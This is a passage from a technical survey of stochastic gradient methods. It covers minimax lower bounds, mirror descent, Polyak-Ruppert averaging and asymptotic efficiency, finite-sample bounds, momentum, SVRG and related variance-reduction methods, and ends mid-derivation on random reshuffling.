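Nemirovski and Yudin proved their lower bound for parameter sets that are unit balls, with gradients measured in the matching norm. Agarwal and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its journal version in 2012, extended it to other shapes and found how the number of parameters d enters. They use d coins, one for each coordinate of w, and an oracle that shows one toss of one randomly chosen coin per query. Each coin then gets only about T/d tosses, which cannot reveal its bias unless δ is at least of order √(d/T). If the parameter set contains a cube that reaches a distance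 r from its centre along each axis, and the gradients have length at most G, no method can guarantee an error below a constant times

G r √(d/T),

once T is large compared with d.

This matches the upper bound DG/√T, even though that bound has no d in it, because the corners of the cube are r√d from its centre. For the cube, then, D = r√d, and DG/√T equals Gr√(d/T). The largest cube inside a ball of radius 1 has r = 1/√d, so the lower bound on the ball is G/√T for every d.

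The guarantee also depends on whether G limits the length of the gradient or the size of each of its coordinates. If G limits each coordinate, the length can be as large as G√d, and SGD's guarantee worsens by a factor of √d. No method can avoid this factor on the cube, but *mirror descent*, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced, does better on the *simplex*, the set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. It replaces the squared distance in the proof above with a measure of distance suited to the set. On the simplex, with a distance based on entropy, the update multiplies each weight w_i by exp(−ηg_i) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Nemirovski and colleagues prove that its error is at most G√(2 log d)/√T. For d = 1,000 that is about 3.7G/√T, against about 32G/√T for SGD, so SGD would need about 72 times as many examples for the same guarantee. If the gradients have only a few nonzero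 coordinates, however, SGD's guarantee can be slightly better.

| Parameter set | What G limits | Lower bound | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 | Length of gradient | G/√T | G/√T (SGD) |
| Cube from −1 to 1 | Length of gradient | G√(d/T) | G√(d/T) (SGD) |
| Cube from −1 to 1 | Each coordinate | Gd/√T | Gd/√T (SGD) |
| Weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 | Each coordinate | G/√T | G√(log d)/√T (mirror descent) |

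The table leaves out constant factors. The bound in the third row is discouraging for large models, but it assumes that all d coordinates of w* matter. If at most k of them are nonzero, Agarwal and colleagues show that the error is of order Gk√(log(d/k))/√T when k is much smaller than d. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, the factor falls from 10,000 to about 26.

### The faster rate under strong convexity

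If the loss on every example is μ-strongly convex, it lies above its tangents by at least (μ/2)‖w − w*‖². Inserting this into the proof and taking steps η(t) = 1/(μt) gives

E[P(w(t)) − P(w*)] ≤ (μ/2)[(t − 1)a(t) − t·a(t+1)] + G²/(2μt).

The bracketed terms again cancel when added, and the remaining terms add up to at most G²(1 + log T)/(2μ), so the average iterate has expected excess risk of at most G²(1 + log T)/(2μT). By 2010 Hazan and Kale, and Juditsky and Nesterov, had modified the algorithm to remove the logarithm, giving a rate of order G²/(μT).

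Agarwal and colleagues also use coins to prove that this rate is the best possible. They add a quadratic to each coin's loss, so that a bias of δ shifts the minimiser by an amount proportional to δ/μ instead of sending it to the far end of the set. The excess risk near the minimiser is proportional to μ times the squared distance from it, which here is δ²/μ. T tosses still cannot detect a δ of order 1/√T, so the unavoidable error is of order 1/(μT).

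Their lower bound, which they prove for cubes, is essentially the smaller of G²/(μT) and the 1/√T rate for general convex losses. When μ is small, no method can therefore reach the fast rate until it has seen many examples, about a million in the earlier case of G = D = 1 and μ = 0.001.

### Robust steps, tested against the empirical risk minimiser

The step D/(G√T) requires estimates of D and G. If a user takes θ times the right step, the two terms in the proof become DG/(2θ√T) and θDG/(2√T), and Nemirovski and colleagues note that the bound grows by a factor of at most max(θ, 1/θ). A step ten times too large or too small makes the guarantee about five times worse. This is why they call the method *robust* stochastic approximation, in contrast to steps proportional to 1/t, where overestimating the curvature by a factor of five can make convergence extremely slow. If T is unknown, steps proportional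 to 1/√t reach the same rate when the algorithm averages a fixed fraction of the most recent iterates. Nemirovski and Yudin had realised in 1978 that the search points need not converge if the algorithm returns their average.

Operations researchers at the time mostly preferred *sample average approximation*, their name for drawing a sample and minimising the empirical risk with a good deterministic solver. Stochastic approximation had a reputation for performing poorly. Nemirovski and colleagues compared the two on three planning problems with simulated data: choosing weights to optimise an expected utility, adding capacity to maximise the flow through a network with random failures, and expanding a telecommunications network under random demand with about 10⁷⁰ possible scenarios. The table gives the objective value and the computing time for the largest version of each problem, with 4,000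 samples.

| Problem | Parameters | Mirror descent | SGD | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility (lower is better) | 5,000 | −5.594 in 49 s | −5.535 in 77 s | −5.597 in 1,283 s |
| Network flow (higher is better) | 5,000 | 0.1334 in 56 s | 0.1310 in 127 s | 0.1293 in 1,885 s |
| Telecommunications (lower is better) | 89 | 9.915 in 23 s | 9.966 in 23 s | 9.877 in 849 s |

Mirror descent was about as accurate as the ERM and between 26 and 37 times faster. On the telecommunications problem with 2,000 samples, the averages over 100 runs were 9.997 for mirror descent and 9.994 for the ERM, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for each. The ERM also did well with 4,000 samples and 5,000 parameters, where the theoretical estimate, which includes a factor of d, gave no useful guarantee.

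The comparison favours the stochastic methods in two ways. Nemirovski and colleagues chose θ after trials on one of the utility problems, where mirror descent with 2,000 samples reached −7.90 with θ = 5 but only −6.94 with θ = 0.1. They also computed about log₂ T different averages in each run and used additional samples to choose the best one, and the reported times exclude this work.

Objective values understate the difference between mirror descent and SGD because most of each value is the minimum itself. Nemirovski and colleagues could compute that minimum for the utility problem. With 1,000 parameters and 2,000 samples, mirror descent exceeded it by 0.011 and SGD by 0.058. Even with 20,000 samples, SGD exceeded it by 0.028. Theory predicts an advantage for mirror descent on this problem because the feasible set is a simplex, and they wrote that the surprising fact was that SGD "works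 at all".

Robust stochastic approximation later became a baseline for new methods. *A single cut proximal bundle* (2022) introduced a method that builds a simple model of the objective from past gradients. The method has optimal complexity and needs no estimates of the problem's constants. It substantially outperformed robust stochastic approximation on every instance in the paper's experiments.

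## Averaging the iterates to reach the best asymptotic variance, 1988 to 2026

SGD attains the best worst-case rate, but it does much worse than the ERM on an easy problem such as the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Such gaps show up under the other standard, the limit of n times the excess risk on one fixed problem. On regular problems the ERM's limit, σ², has an explicit formula. SGD reaches the same limit if it takes fairly large steps and returns the average of its iterates.

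### Where σ²/n comes from

Let H be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of P at w*, and suppose that P curves upward there in every direction. Let V be the covariance matrix of ∇ℓ(w*; z), the gradient of one random example's loss at w*. This gradient averages to zero because w* minimises P.

For large n the ERM ŵ lies close to w*, and in that region the gradient of Pₙ is nearly linear, with slope close to H. The gradient of Pₙ is zero at ŵ, so

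0 = ∇Pₙ(ŵ) ≈ ∇Pₙ(w*) + H(ŵ − w*), and hence ŵ − w* ≈ −H⁻¹∇Pₙ(w*).

The vector ∇Pₙ(w*) is an average of n independent vectors with mean zero and covariance V. Its own covariance is V/n, and by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the covariance of ŵ − w* approximately

H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n.

Near w* the excess risk is about ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*). Taking its expectation with this covariance cancels one H against one H⁻¹ and leaves

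σ²/n, with σ² = ½ E[∇ℓ(w*; z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*; z)].

This is half the average squared length of the stochastic gradient at w*, measured in a norm that gives more weight to flat directions. With one parameter, curvature h and noise variance s², it is s²/(2h). In the mean example h and s² are both 1, so it is 1/2, and dividing by n gives the familiar 1/(2n).

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct statistical model, V equals H, as Chewi shows, and σ² is d/2. Each parameter then adds 1/(2n) to the excess risk. A correct logistic model with 100 parameters and 10,000 examples would have an excess risk of about 0.005 in this approximation, whatever the length of w*. The worst-case bound for the same sample size was 1 when w* had length 100. The estimate of 0.005 holds only once n is large enough for the gradient to be nearly linear between w* and ŵ. A long w* requires a larger n, because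 the logistic loss is almost flat where predictions are nearly certain.

### Large steps, then an average

With steps c/t, the last iterate cannot match the ERM in every direction when the curvature differs between directions. Attempts to adapt the steps to the data began well before Lai and Robbins made theirs. *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm* describes a scheme that Kesten proposed in 1958, which sets the step size from the number of times the iterates have reversed direction.

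Ruppert in 1988, and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, found a remedy that needs no estimate of the curvature. The algorithm takes steps proportional to t^(−γ), with γ strictly between ½ and 1, so the steps shrink more slowly than 1/t. The iterates stay noisy, but the algorithm returns their average w̄.

A quadratic P shows why this works. Suppose that each stochastic gradient is the true gradient plus independent noise, g(t) = H(w(t) − w*) + ξ(t), and keep the step η constant for now. The SGD update rearranges to

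H(w(t) − w*) = (w(t) − w(t+1))/η − ξ(t).

Average both sides over t = 1 to T. The differences w(t) − w(t+1) cancel except for the two ends, so

w̄ − w* = −H⁻¹ξ̄ + H⁻¹(w(1) − w(T+1))/(ηT),

where ξ̄ is the average of the noise. The first term, −H⁻¹ξ̄, is exactly the error of the ERM on the same T examples. The second term contains everything that depends on the step size, and it shrinks like 1/T, while the first shrinks only like 1/√T. Suvorikova, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *When Momentum Helps Polyak-Ruppert Averaging*, prove a version of this identity that also covers methods with momentum.

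With one parameter and curvature h, the noise ξ(t) in a single step displaces the next iterate by −ηξ(t), and each later step shrinks the displacement by a factor of 1 − ηh. The displacements of all later iterates sum to −ξ(t)/h whatever the step size, because a larger step makes the displacement larger but also shorter-lived. Every example therefore gets nearly equal weight in w̄, as it does in a sample mean.

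In the mean example with η = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the last iterate was far worse than the sample mean. If SGD starts at distance 1 from m, the average of all the iterates has an expected excess risk within 1% of the sample mean's.

### Why the exponent lies between ½ and 1

When the loss is not quadratic, a constant step size no longer suffices, because the gradient of P differs from H(w − w*) by a remainder of order ‖w − w*‖². With a constant step size η, the squared distance of the iterates from w* settles at a level proportional to η, so their average stays a distance of order η from w* however long SGD runs.

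With steps t^(−γ), the expected squared distance to w* falls like t^(−γ), and the average remainder over T steps is of order T^(−γ). This is negligible beside the statistical error, which is of order T^(−1/2), only if γ is above ½. The end term in the identity sets the upper limit on γ. The last iterate is about √η(T) from w*, so this term is of order √η(T)/(η(T)T) = T^(γ/2 − 1), which is smaller than T^(−1/2) only if γ is below 1.

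Chewi states the resulting theorem for a P that is smooth and strongly convex with bounded third derivatives. The gradient noise must have slightly more than two finite moments, and its covariance must converge to V as the iterates converge. Then the distribution of √T(w̄ − w*) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance H⁻¹VH⁻¹, the same limit as for the ERM. The noise at step t depends on earlier noise through w(t), but it has mean zero given the past, and a central limit theorem for such sequences (martingale differences) applies. Under moment conditions, Fang, Koike and Su (2026), in *Martingale central limit theorems in p-Wasserstein distance*, bound the distance to the normal distribution by order (log n)/√n if every step contributes its share of the noise in every direction, but only by order n^(−1/6) in general.

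The theorem does not show how large T must be. With γ = ¾ and step sizes of exactly t^(−3/4), the first 10,000 step sizes add up to about 37, so along a direction of curvature 0.01 the starting error is still at 69% of its original size. After a million steps it is still at 29%. The theorem does not distinguish this problem from one where the starting error is negligible after 100 steps.

Convergence in distribution does not control the expected excess risk either. Consider an estimator that equals the sample mean except with probability 1/n, when it lands at distance n from m. It has the same limiting distribution as the sample mean, but its expected squared error grows like n. Kong and Srikant (2026), in *Finite-Sample Wasserstein Bounds and Concentration Inequalities for Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation*, point out that the central limit theorem alone gives neither a finite-sample tail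 bound nor convergence of moments. They then supply both, up to error terms that vanish as n grows. They average only the second half of the iterates, so the limiting covariance is H⁻¹VH⁻¹ divided by n/2 instead of n.

### In what sense no method does better

No lower bound above zero can hold for a single problem, because the rule "output w*" has no error on it. In the 1970s Hájek and Le Cam solved this by measuring a method's worst error over a small neighbourhood of the problem, with a radius that shrinks like 1/√n. Problems that close together are hard to tell apart using n examples.

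The mean example makes the argument concrete. Let the draws be normal with variance 1, and draw the true mean m itself from a normal distribution centred at some known m₀ with standard deviation τ/√n. The best possible estimator combines the data with this knowledge, and Bayes' rule gives its expected squared error as

(1/n) · τ²/(1 + τ²).

With n = 10,000 and τ = 10, m typically lies within about 0.1 of m₀. Even an estimator designed for that neighbourhood improves on the sample mean by only 1% on average there. If n goes to infinity first and then τ does, the possible improvement shrinks to zero.

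Chewi notes that the same holds for maximum likelihood in general. The limiting covariance H⁻¹ is the Cramér–Rao lower bound for unbiased estimators, and the local minimax argument removes the restriction to unbiased ones. Averaged SGD has the same limiting covariance, so it is optimal in the same sense. Duchi and Ruan (2021), in *Asymptotic optimality in stochastic optimization*, extended the theory to stochastic convex problems without assuming a parametric model. They also found that standard stochastic gradient methods do not reach the best covariance when w* lies on the curved boundary of a constraint set. A method has to follow the boundary to do so.

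For finite n, a biased estimator can still beat the ERM. The constant guess m₀ is better than the sample mean whenever m lies within 1/√n of m₀. Averaged SGD has a milder version of this bias, because w̄ stays closer to its starting point than the ERM does. In the mean example with η = 0.1 and 20 draws, the formulas of Suvorikova and colleagues imply that w̄ has a lower expected squared error than the sample mean if the start is within 0.4 of m, and a 62% lower error if the start is exactly at m.

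The effect is stronger with more parameters. James and Stein showed in 1961 that, for three or more means with normal noise of known variance, pulling the sample means towards a fixed point gives a lower total squared error than the sample means themselves, whatever the true means are. With 100 means whose true values equal that point, the error is 2/n instead of 100/n. For any other fixed true values, the relative gain disappears as n grows, so σ²/n remains the right limit, but with many parameters n may have to be very large before the limit is a good approximation.

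### Bounds for finite n

In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2011), Moulines and Bach proved an error bound for averaged SGD that holds at every step n. For smooth, strongly convex problems and step sizes Cn^(−γ) with γ between ½ and 1, the leading term has the same constant as the ERM's error. C and the starting error appear only in terms that decay faster.

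These corrections still depend on the smallest curvature μ, which can be close to zero. Two years later, in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, Bach and Moulines removed strong convexity for the two most common losses. For least squares, plain averaged SGD with a constant step achieves the 1/n rate. For logistic regression they split the work in two. Averaged SGD first finds a point w̃ with excess risk of order 1/√n. The algorithm then replaces the loss with its quadratic approximation around w̃ and runs averaged SGD with a constant step on that, using the gradients

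∇ℓ(w̃; z) + ∇²ℓ(w̃; z)(w − w̃).

The second derivative of the logistic loss on one example is a number times xxᵀ, so this takes little more computation than an ordinary gradient. Minimising the approximation is a Newton step, which roughly squares a small error, turning 1/√n into 1/n. This does not contradict the earlier 1/√T lower bound, because the coin problems behind that bound have linear losses minimised on the edge of the set, where the slope is not zero.

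ROOT-SGD, which Li, Mou, Wainwright and Jordan introduced in 2020, averages gradients instead of iterates. At step t it computes the gradient of the new example at both the current point and the previous one:

v(t) = ∇ℓ(w(t); z_t) + ((t−1)/t) · (v(t−1) − ∇ℓ(w(t−1); z_t)), w(t+1) = w(t) − ηv(t).

If the noise is additive, the bracket removes the old point's gradient from the running average and the new gradient replaces it, so v(t) equals the true gradient at w(t) plus the average of all the noise so far. The update then amounts to gradient descent on the empirical risk of the examples seen so far, and it computes two gradients per example. Li and colleagues proved that the last iterate attains the optimal leading term with a constant of exactly one, plus a correction of order n^(−3/2) if the Hessian is Lipschitz.

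### The starting error and momentum

The end term in the identity for quadratics also shows when the starting error stops mattering. Along the flattest direction, with step 1/L, a starting error e contributes about κe/T to the average, while the noise contributes about s/(μ√T). Let θ = μe/s, the size of the initial gradient in that direction relative to the noise. The two contributions are equal at T = θ²κ², so the average needs many more than κ² steps to match the ERM.

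Momentum shortens this wait. *Heavy ball* adds a fraction of the previous move to each new step, and *Nesterov's method* also evaluates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that with either method the starting error becomes negligible once T is much larger than κ, rather than κ². The table shows the error relative to the ERM's, calculated from their formulas for κ = 100, θ = 1 and one example per step. A value of 1 means the two errors are equal.

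| Steps | SGD, flattest direction | Nesterov, flattest direction | Heavy ball, flattest direction | Heavy ball, steepest direction (variance only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.85 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 100,000 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The momentum that makes heavy ball fast also raises its variance in the steepest direction, where it exceeds the ERM's by a relative amount of about κ^(3/2)/(8T). With 10,000 steps, this excess is negligible at κ = 100, but at κ = 10,000 it makes the variance more than thirteen times the ERM's. Nesterov's method avoids this problem, with a relative variance error of at most 30√κ/T in every direction.

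Momentum does not improve the limiting covariance, which is the same for all three methods. In practice it helps mainly when training in batches, where larger batches mean fewer steps for a fixed number of examples N. The starting error becomes as large as the statistical error at a batch size of about √N/(θκ) for SGD and √N/(θ√κ) for heavy ball. With N = 10⁸, κ = 100 and θ = 1, these batch sizes are 100 and 1,000.

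These thresholds apply to an average over the whole run. Discarding early iterates also reduces the effect of the starting point. With κ = 100, dropping the first 1,000 of 10,000 iterates cuts the starting error to less than 0.01% of its original size and raises the variance by about 10%, far less than the doubling in the table. The thresholds are also specific to quadratics with additive noise. For other smooth, strongly convex losses, Suvorikova and colleagues show that a tail average of Nesterov's method matches the ERM to leading order if the early phase is long enough and the batches grow.

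### How many steps a confidence interval needs

Users of the limit theorem often want a confidence interval for w* as well as an estimate. Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ask how fast the stated coverage becomes accurate. They study one parameter and an easy loss,

P(w) = w²/2 + (w − sin w)/2,

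whose curvature always lies between ½ and 3/2. SGD starts at the minimiser, so no starting error interferes. Even so, the gap between the distribution of w̄ and its normal limit is of order n^(1/2 − γ) + n^(γ − 1).

The term n^(1/2 − γ) arises because the loss is flatter to the left of the minimum than to the right, so the iterates drift further left and bias the average. The term n^(γ − 1) arises because the variance of the average has not yet settled at its limit. The two terms balance at γ = ¾, where both are of order n^(−1/4). Reducing the coverage error to ε therefore takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps, although the width of the interval shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. With the constants from their lower bound, getting the coverage of one-sided intervals right to within one percentage point at every confidence level takes roughly 550,000 steps, and getting it right to within a tenth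 of a percentage point takes about 5.5 billion.

The excess risk also stays above its limit for a long time. In the same example at γ = ¾, the variance of the linearised average exceeds its limiting value by a fraction 2n^(−1/4) to leading order, which is about 20% after 10,000 steps and 6% after a million.

All this assumes that the user knows the limiting variance. Estimating it from the iterates and step sizes of a single run requires learning the curvature, but iterates close to w* contain little information about the curvature. Lai and Robbins met the same difficulty in the 1970s. Belomestny and colleagues prove that the worst-case relative error of such an estimate falls no faster than n^(−(1−γ)/2). Keeping the errors in both the normal approximation and the variance estimate to at most ε therefore takes at least on the order of ε⁻⁶ steps, even with the best exponent, γ = ⅔. The bound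 applies only to methods that estimate the variance without using the raw examples or second derivatives, which would reveal the curvature directly. Some procedures for building confidence intervals do not estimate the variance at all.

When the gradient noise has infinite variance, V does not exist and there is no σ²/n to match. *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Blanchet, Glynn and Yang, 2026) treats noise whose chance of exceeding r falls like r^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. The distance from w̄ to w* then shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/α)), up to slowly varying factors, which gives n^(−1/3) for α = 1.5. The limiting distribution of the error is not normal. Averaging still has an advantage, because its limit has no more spread in any direction than that of the last iterate with steps c/n, and it avoids the requirement that c exceed a threshold set by the unknown smallest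 curvature.

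## Minimising the empirical risk with repeated passes, 2008 to 2026

In the limit, a single pass of averaged SGD does as well as the ERM. Most people who train on a stored dataset still make many passes over it to lower the empirical risk Pₙ itself. How accurately they should minimise it depends on whether they run out of examples or computing time first.

### When computing time is the limit

Bottou and Bousquet called a learning problem *small-scale* if the number of examples limits it and *large-scale* if computing time does. On a small-scale problem there is enough time to minimise Pₙ almost exactly, so the choice of optimiser affects only how long training takes. On a large-scale problem, minimising Pₙ more precisely leaves less time to process further examples, so an optimiser that is worse at minimising Pₙ can reach a lower expected risk in the same computing time.

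Their comparison concerns a linear model with d parameters and a convex loss. They assumed an estimation error of order ((d/n) log(n/d))^α, where the exponent α lies between ½ and 1 and depends on the problem. Getting this error down to ε takes about (d/ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε) examples. The learner must also bring Pₙ to within some tolerance ρ of its minimum, and the comparison sets ρ to about ε. The total time is then the time per step multiplied by the number of steps:

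| Method | Time per step | Steps to bring Pₙ within ρ of its minimum | Time to reach error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nd | κ log(1/ρ) | (d²κ/ε^(1/α)) log²(1/ε) |
| Second-order gradient descent | d² + nd | log log(1/ρ) | (d²/ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε) log log(1/ε) |
| SGD | d | νκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ε |
| Second-order SGD | d² | ν/ρ | d²ν/ε |

The second-order methods multiply each gradient by the inverse of the Hessian at ŵ, which Bottou and Bousquet optimistically assumed to be known. The constant ν bounds the trace of H⁻¹V and is therefore about 2σ². The table leaves out constant factors and the approximation error.

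SGD is a poor optimiser, since it needs on the order of 1/ρ steps where gradient descent needs log(1/ρ). But its running time does not depend on n, the number of training examples. If the training set is large enough, SGD reaches the target before it has seen every example, and its bound then applies directly to new data. With α = ½, a tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the time for gradient descent by more than 100 and the time for SGD by 10.

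With α = 1 the comparison is closer, because both times grow like 1/ε up to logarithmic factors. If ν is about d, as for a correct likelihood model, gradient descent has the shorter time in the table whenever κ exceeds log²(1/ε), which is about 48 for ε = 0.001. The κ² factor for SGD is too pessimistic. The error formula for steps c/t gives a factor of only about κ/4 for large κ, and averaging the iterates removes this factor once the run is long enough, so that SGD matches second-order SGD.

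In a longer version of the paper, Bottou and Bousquet tested the argument on 781,265 news documents with 47,152 features each. They first trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose convex loss has a kink. The standard solver, SVMLight, took 23,642 seconds (about six and a half hours) and reached a test error of 6.02%. A newer solver reached 6.03% in 66 seconds, and SGD reached 6.02% in 1.4 seconds. With the logistic loss, SGD took 2.3 seconds and TRON, a fast second-order solver, took 30 to 44 seconds, again with nearly equal test errors. TRON could find the minimum training loss to ten digits in under a minute, which SGD could not do, but the test loss had stopped falling long before TRON overtook SGD on the training loss.

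### The noise floor on a stored training set

When examples are scarce, or when someone needs ŵ itself, it makes sense to treat Pₙ as a finite sum and minimise it exactly. Plain SGD with a constant step cannot do this, because its iterates keep fluctuating around ŵ just as they do around w* in a single pass. For example, if the training set contains only 1 and −1 and the loss is ½(w − z)², then ŵ = 0. By the recursion from the mean example, the expected squared error again settles at η/(2 − η).

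The size of the floor depends on

σ*² = (1/n) Σ ‖∇ℓ(ŵ; zᵢ)‖²,

the mean squared length of the gradients at the minimum. For smooth convex losses and a start at distance D from ŵ, the average of T iterates has an expected excess training loss of at most order

D²/(ηT) + ησ*².

Averaging removes the floor on a quadratic, but not in general. Suppose a one-dimensional loss has curvature L to the right of its minimum and L/2 to the left. The iterates spread over a width of order σ*√(η/L) and drift towards the flatter side, so their average misses the minimum by a similar amount, which adds about ησ*² to the loss. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, proves that both terms are unavoidable, up to constant factors, for SGD with a constant step size on the worst smooth convex problem. In general, the floor disappears only if all examples share a minimiser, so that σ*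 = 0.

In *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction*, Johnson and Zhang (2013) used SGD to train regularised logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With a relatively large constant step, the training loss fell quickly and then oscillated above the minimum. With a small step, it could get closer, but only after many passes. Shrinking the step over time removes this gap but limits the rate to about 1/t. Gradient descent has no noise and reduces the error of a smooth and strongly convex loss by a constant factor at every step, but each step needs n gradients.

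### Variance reduction with SVRG

Johnson and Zhang's method, *stochastic variance reduced gradient* (SVRG), has the cheap steps of SGD and the fast convergence of gradient descent. It works in stages:

1. Store a copy w̃ of the current parameters, the *snapshot*.
2. Go through the whole training set once to compute the full gradient ∇Pₙ(w̃).
3. Take m steps w(t+1) = w(t) − ηv(t), starting from w̃. For each step, draw an example i at random and use the corrected gradient v(t) = ∇ℓ(w(t); zᵢ) − ∇ℓ(w̃; zᵢ) + ∇Pₙ(w̃).
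4. Choose one of the iterates as the next snapshot and start again.

The correction ∇Pₙ(w̃) − ∇ℓ(w̃; zᵢ) averages to zero over i, so v(t) is still an unbiased estimate of ∇Pₙ(w(t)). If example i has an unusually large gradient at w(t), it probably has one at w̃ too, and subtracting the second from the first removes most of the noise. With the squared loss ½(w − z)², the subtraction removes all the noise, because the two gradients differ by w(t) − w̃ for every example.

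For other losses, the noise vanishes as w(t) and w̃ approach ŵ. To see how fast, let each example's loss be convex and L-smooth, and write Δ(w) for Pₙ(w) − Pₙ(ŵ). Consider the height of one example's loss above its tangent at ŵ,

hᵢ(w) = ℓ(w; zᵢ) − ℓ(ŵ; zᵢ) − ⟨∇ℓ(ŵ; zᵢ), w − ŵ⟩.

This function is never negative. A gradient step of length 1/L on an L-smooth function lowers it by at least ‖∇hᵢ(w)‖²/(2L), and since hᵢ cannot go below zero, ‖∇hᵢ(w)‖² is at most 2L hᵢ(w). Now average over i. The tangent terms cancel because the gradients at ŵ add up to zero, which leaves

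(1/n) Σ ‖∇ℓ(w; zᵢ) − ∇ℓ(ŵ; zᵢ)‖² ≤ 2LΔ(w).

The corrected gradient v(t) is the difference between ∇ℓ(w(t); zᵢ) − ∇ℓ(ŵ; zᵢ) and the same expression at w̃ with its mean subtracted. Applying the inequality to both parts gives

E‖v(t)‖² ≤ 4L[Δ(w(t)) + Δ(w̃)].

Here this quantity shrinks in proportion to the remaining error, so the step size can stay constant, whereas for plain SGD it tends to σ*² as w(t) approaches the minimum.

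The rest of the proof follows the usual pattern of expanding the squared distance to ŵ and adding up the m steps. If Pₙ is μ-strongly convex and the next snapshot is a randomly chosen iterate, each stage multiplies the expected error Δ(w̃) by at most

1/(μη(1 − 2Lη)m) + 2Lη/(1 − 2Lη).

With η = 0.1/L and m = 50κ, both terms are ¼, so each stage halves the error. A stage computes n gradients for the snapshot and two for each step, or n + 100κ in total. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes on the order of (n + κ) log(1/ε) gradients, compared with nκ log(1/ε) for gradient descent.

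The constants in the theorem are conservative. Johnson and Zhang consider κ = n the most informative case, and in their convex experiments they used m = 2n and took the last iterate as the next snapshot. With κ = n and m = 2n, no step size brings the factor in the theorem below 1. In the experiments, the training error still fell exponentially, and faster than it did for SGD with the best of many step-size schedules.

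### A worked example

The example uses n = 100,000 and κ = 1,000, and the training loss starts 1 above its minimum. One pass takes 100,000 gradients, and SVRG with the constants above uses two passes to halve the error. Kakade's *Optimization for Big data* gives a count of κ/ε steps for SGD, up to problem-dependent constants. Accelerated gradient descent, which is Nesterov's method with full gradients, needs about √κ log(1/ε) passes. The table sets the constants for SGD and accelerated gradient descent to one.

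| Target ε | Gradient descent | Accelerated gradient descent | SGD | SVRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,600 passes | 150 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.0005 | 7,600 | 240 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.000001 | 13,800 | 440 | 10,000 | 40 |

The middle row is roughly the accuracy the data can support, since a correct likelihood model with d = 100 parameters has an estimation error of d/(2n), which is 0.0005 here. At that accuracy SGD and SVRG need about the same number of passes. SVRG's large advantage begins at higher accuracies, where further optimisation hardly affects the loss on new data.

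The table also assumes the same κ for all methods, which favours SVRG. SVRG's proof uses the smoothness constant of the loss on a single example, while gradient descent depends only on the smoothness of the average loss. For the squared loss, one example has curvature ‖x‖² in the direction of x, and the average of ‖x‖² is the sum of the d eigenvalues of the average Hessian. If these eigenvalues are equal, the condition number is 1 for gradient descent and about d for SVRG.

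### Relatives of SVRG and the limits for any method

Two earlier methods, both from 2012, achieve the same order of gradient count with a single new gradient per step, but they need more memory. *Stochastic average gradient* (SAG), by Le Roux, Schmidt and Bach, stores the most recent gradient of every example. Each step replaces one entry and moves along the average of the whole table. *Stochastic dual coordinate ascent* (SDCA), by Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang, keeps one number αᵢ per example. For least squares with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², where the objective is the sum of the n losses plus the penalty, the parameters are w = (1/λ) Σ αᵢxᵢ and the update in Kakade's slides is

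αᵢ ← αᵢ + (yᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ − αᵢ)/(1 + ‖xᵢ‖²/λ),

with a matching change to w. After this update, αᵢ equals the prediction error on example i exactly. At the minimum this holds for all examples at once, so every further update is zero and the noise has vanished without any shrinking of the steps.

For linear models, SAG needs to store only one number per example, because the gradient on an example is a multiple of xᵢ. SVRG can also store one number per example to avoid computing a second gradient in each step. For a neural network, SAG would have to store a whole gradient vector for every example, which is why Johnson and Zhang recommended SVRG there. Frostig and colleagues later replaced the full gradient at the snapshot with an estimate from fresh examples, which turns SVRG into a one-pass method.

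If κ is much larger than n, acceleration helps. One general recipe adds to Pₙ a quadratic penalty centred on a reference point, which lowers the condition number. It then minimises the sum approximately with SVRG or SDCA and moves the reference point with some momentum. Such methods need on the order of (n + √(nκ)) log(1/ε) gradients, with extra logarithmic factors in some versions. With n = 100,000 and κ = 100 million, this is about 30 times fewer than for SVRG. With κ = 1,000 the gain disappears, because the n term dominates the count.

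Agarwal and Bottou showed in 2015 that a method that queries one example's gradient at a time needs at least on the order of n + √(nκ) log(1/ε) queries on the worst problem. Their proof covers only deterministic methods, but nearly all the fast methods are randomised. In 2016, Woodworth and Srebro proved the same bound for randomised methods and a much higher one, of order n√κ log(1/ε), for deterministic methods. Accelerated gradient descent attains the higher bound. The speed-up therefore requires choosing examples at random.

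The √(nκ) term comes from a problem built like a chain, in which a method has to discover the coordinates of the solution one after another. Each link appears in the loss of only one of the n examples, so finding the next link takes about n random queries. Averaging over n examples divides the curvature of each link by n, which reduces the effective condition number to κ/n. The method therefore has to find about √(κ/n) log(1/ε) links. At about n queries per link, the total is about √(nκ) log(1/ε) queries.

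### Reshuffling the data each epoch

All the methods above draw examples with replacement, so n draws miss about 37% of the training set. *Random reshuffling*, which goes through the data in a new random order in every epoch, is closer to practice. It is faster in many experiments but harder to analyse, because each example depends on those already used in the epoch.

The two-number training set shows where the gain comes from. Starting an epoch at w, a step towards 1 followed by a step towards −1 leads to

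(1 − η)²w − η²,

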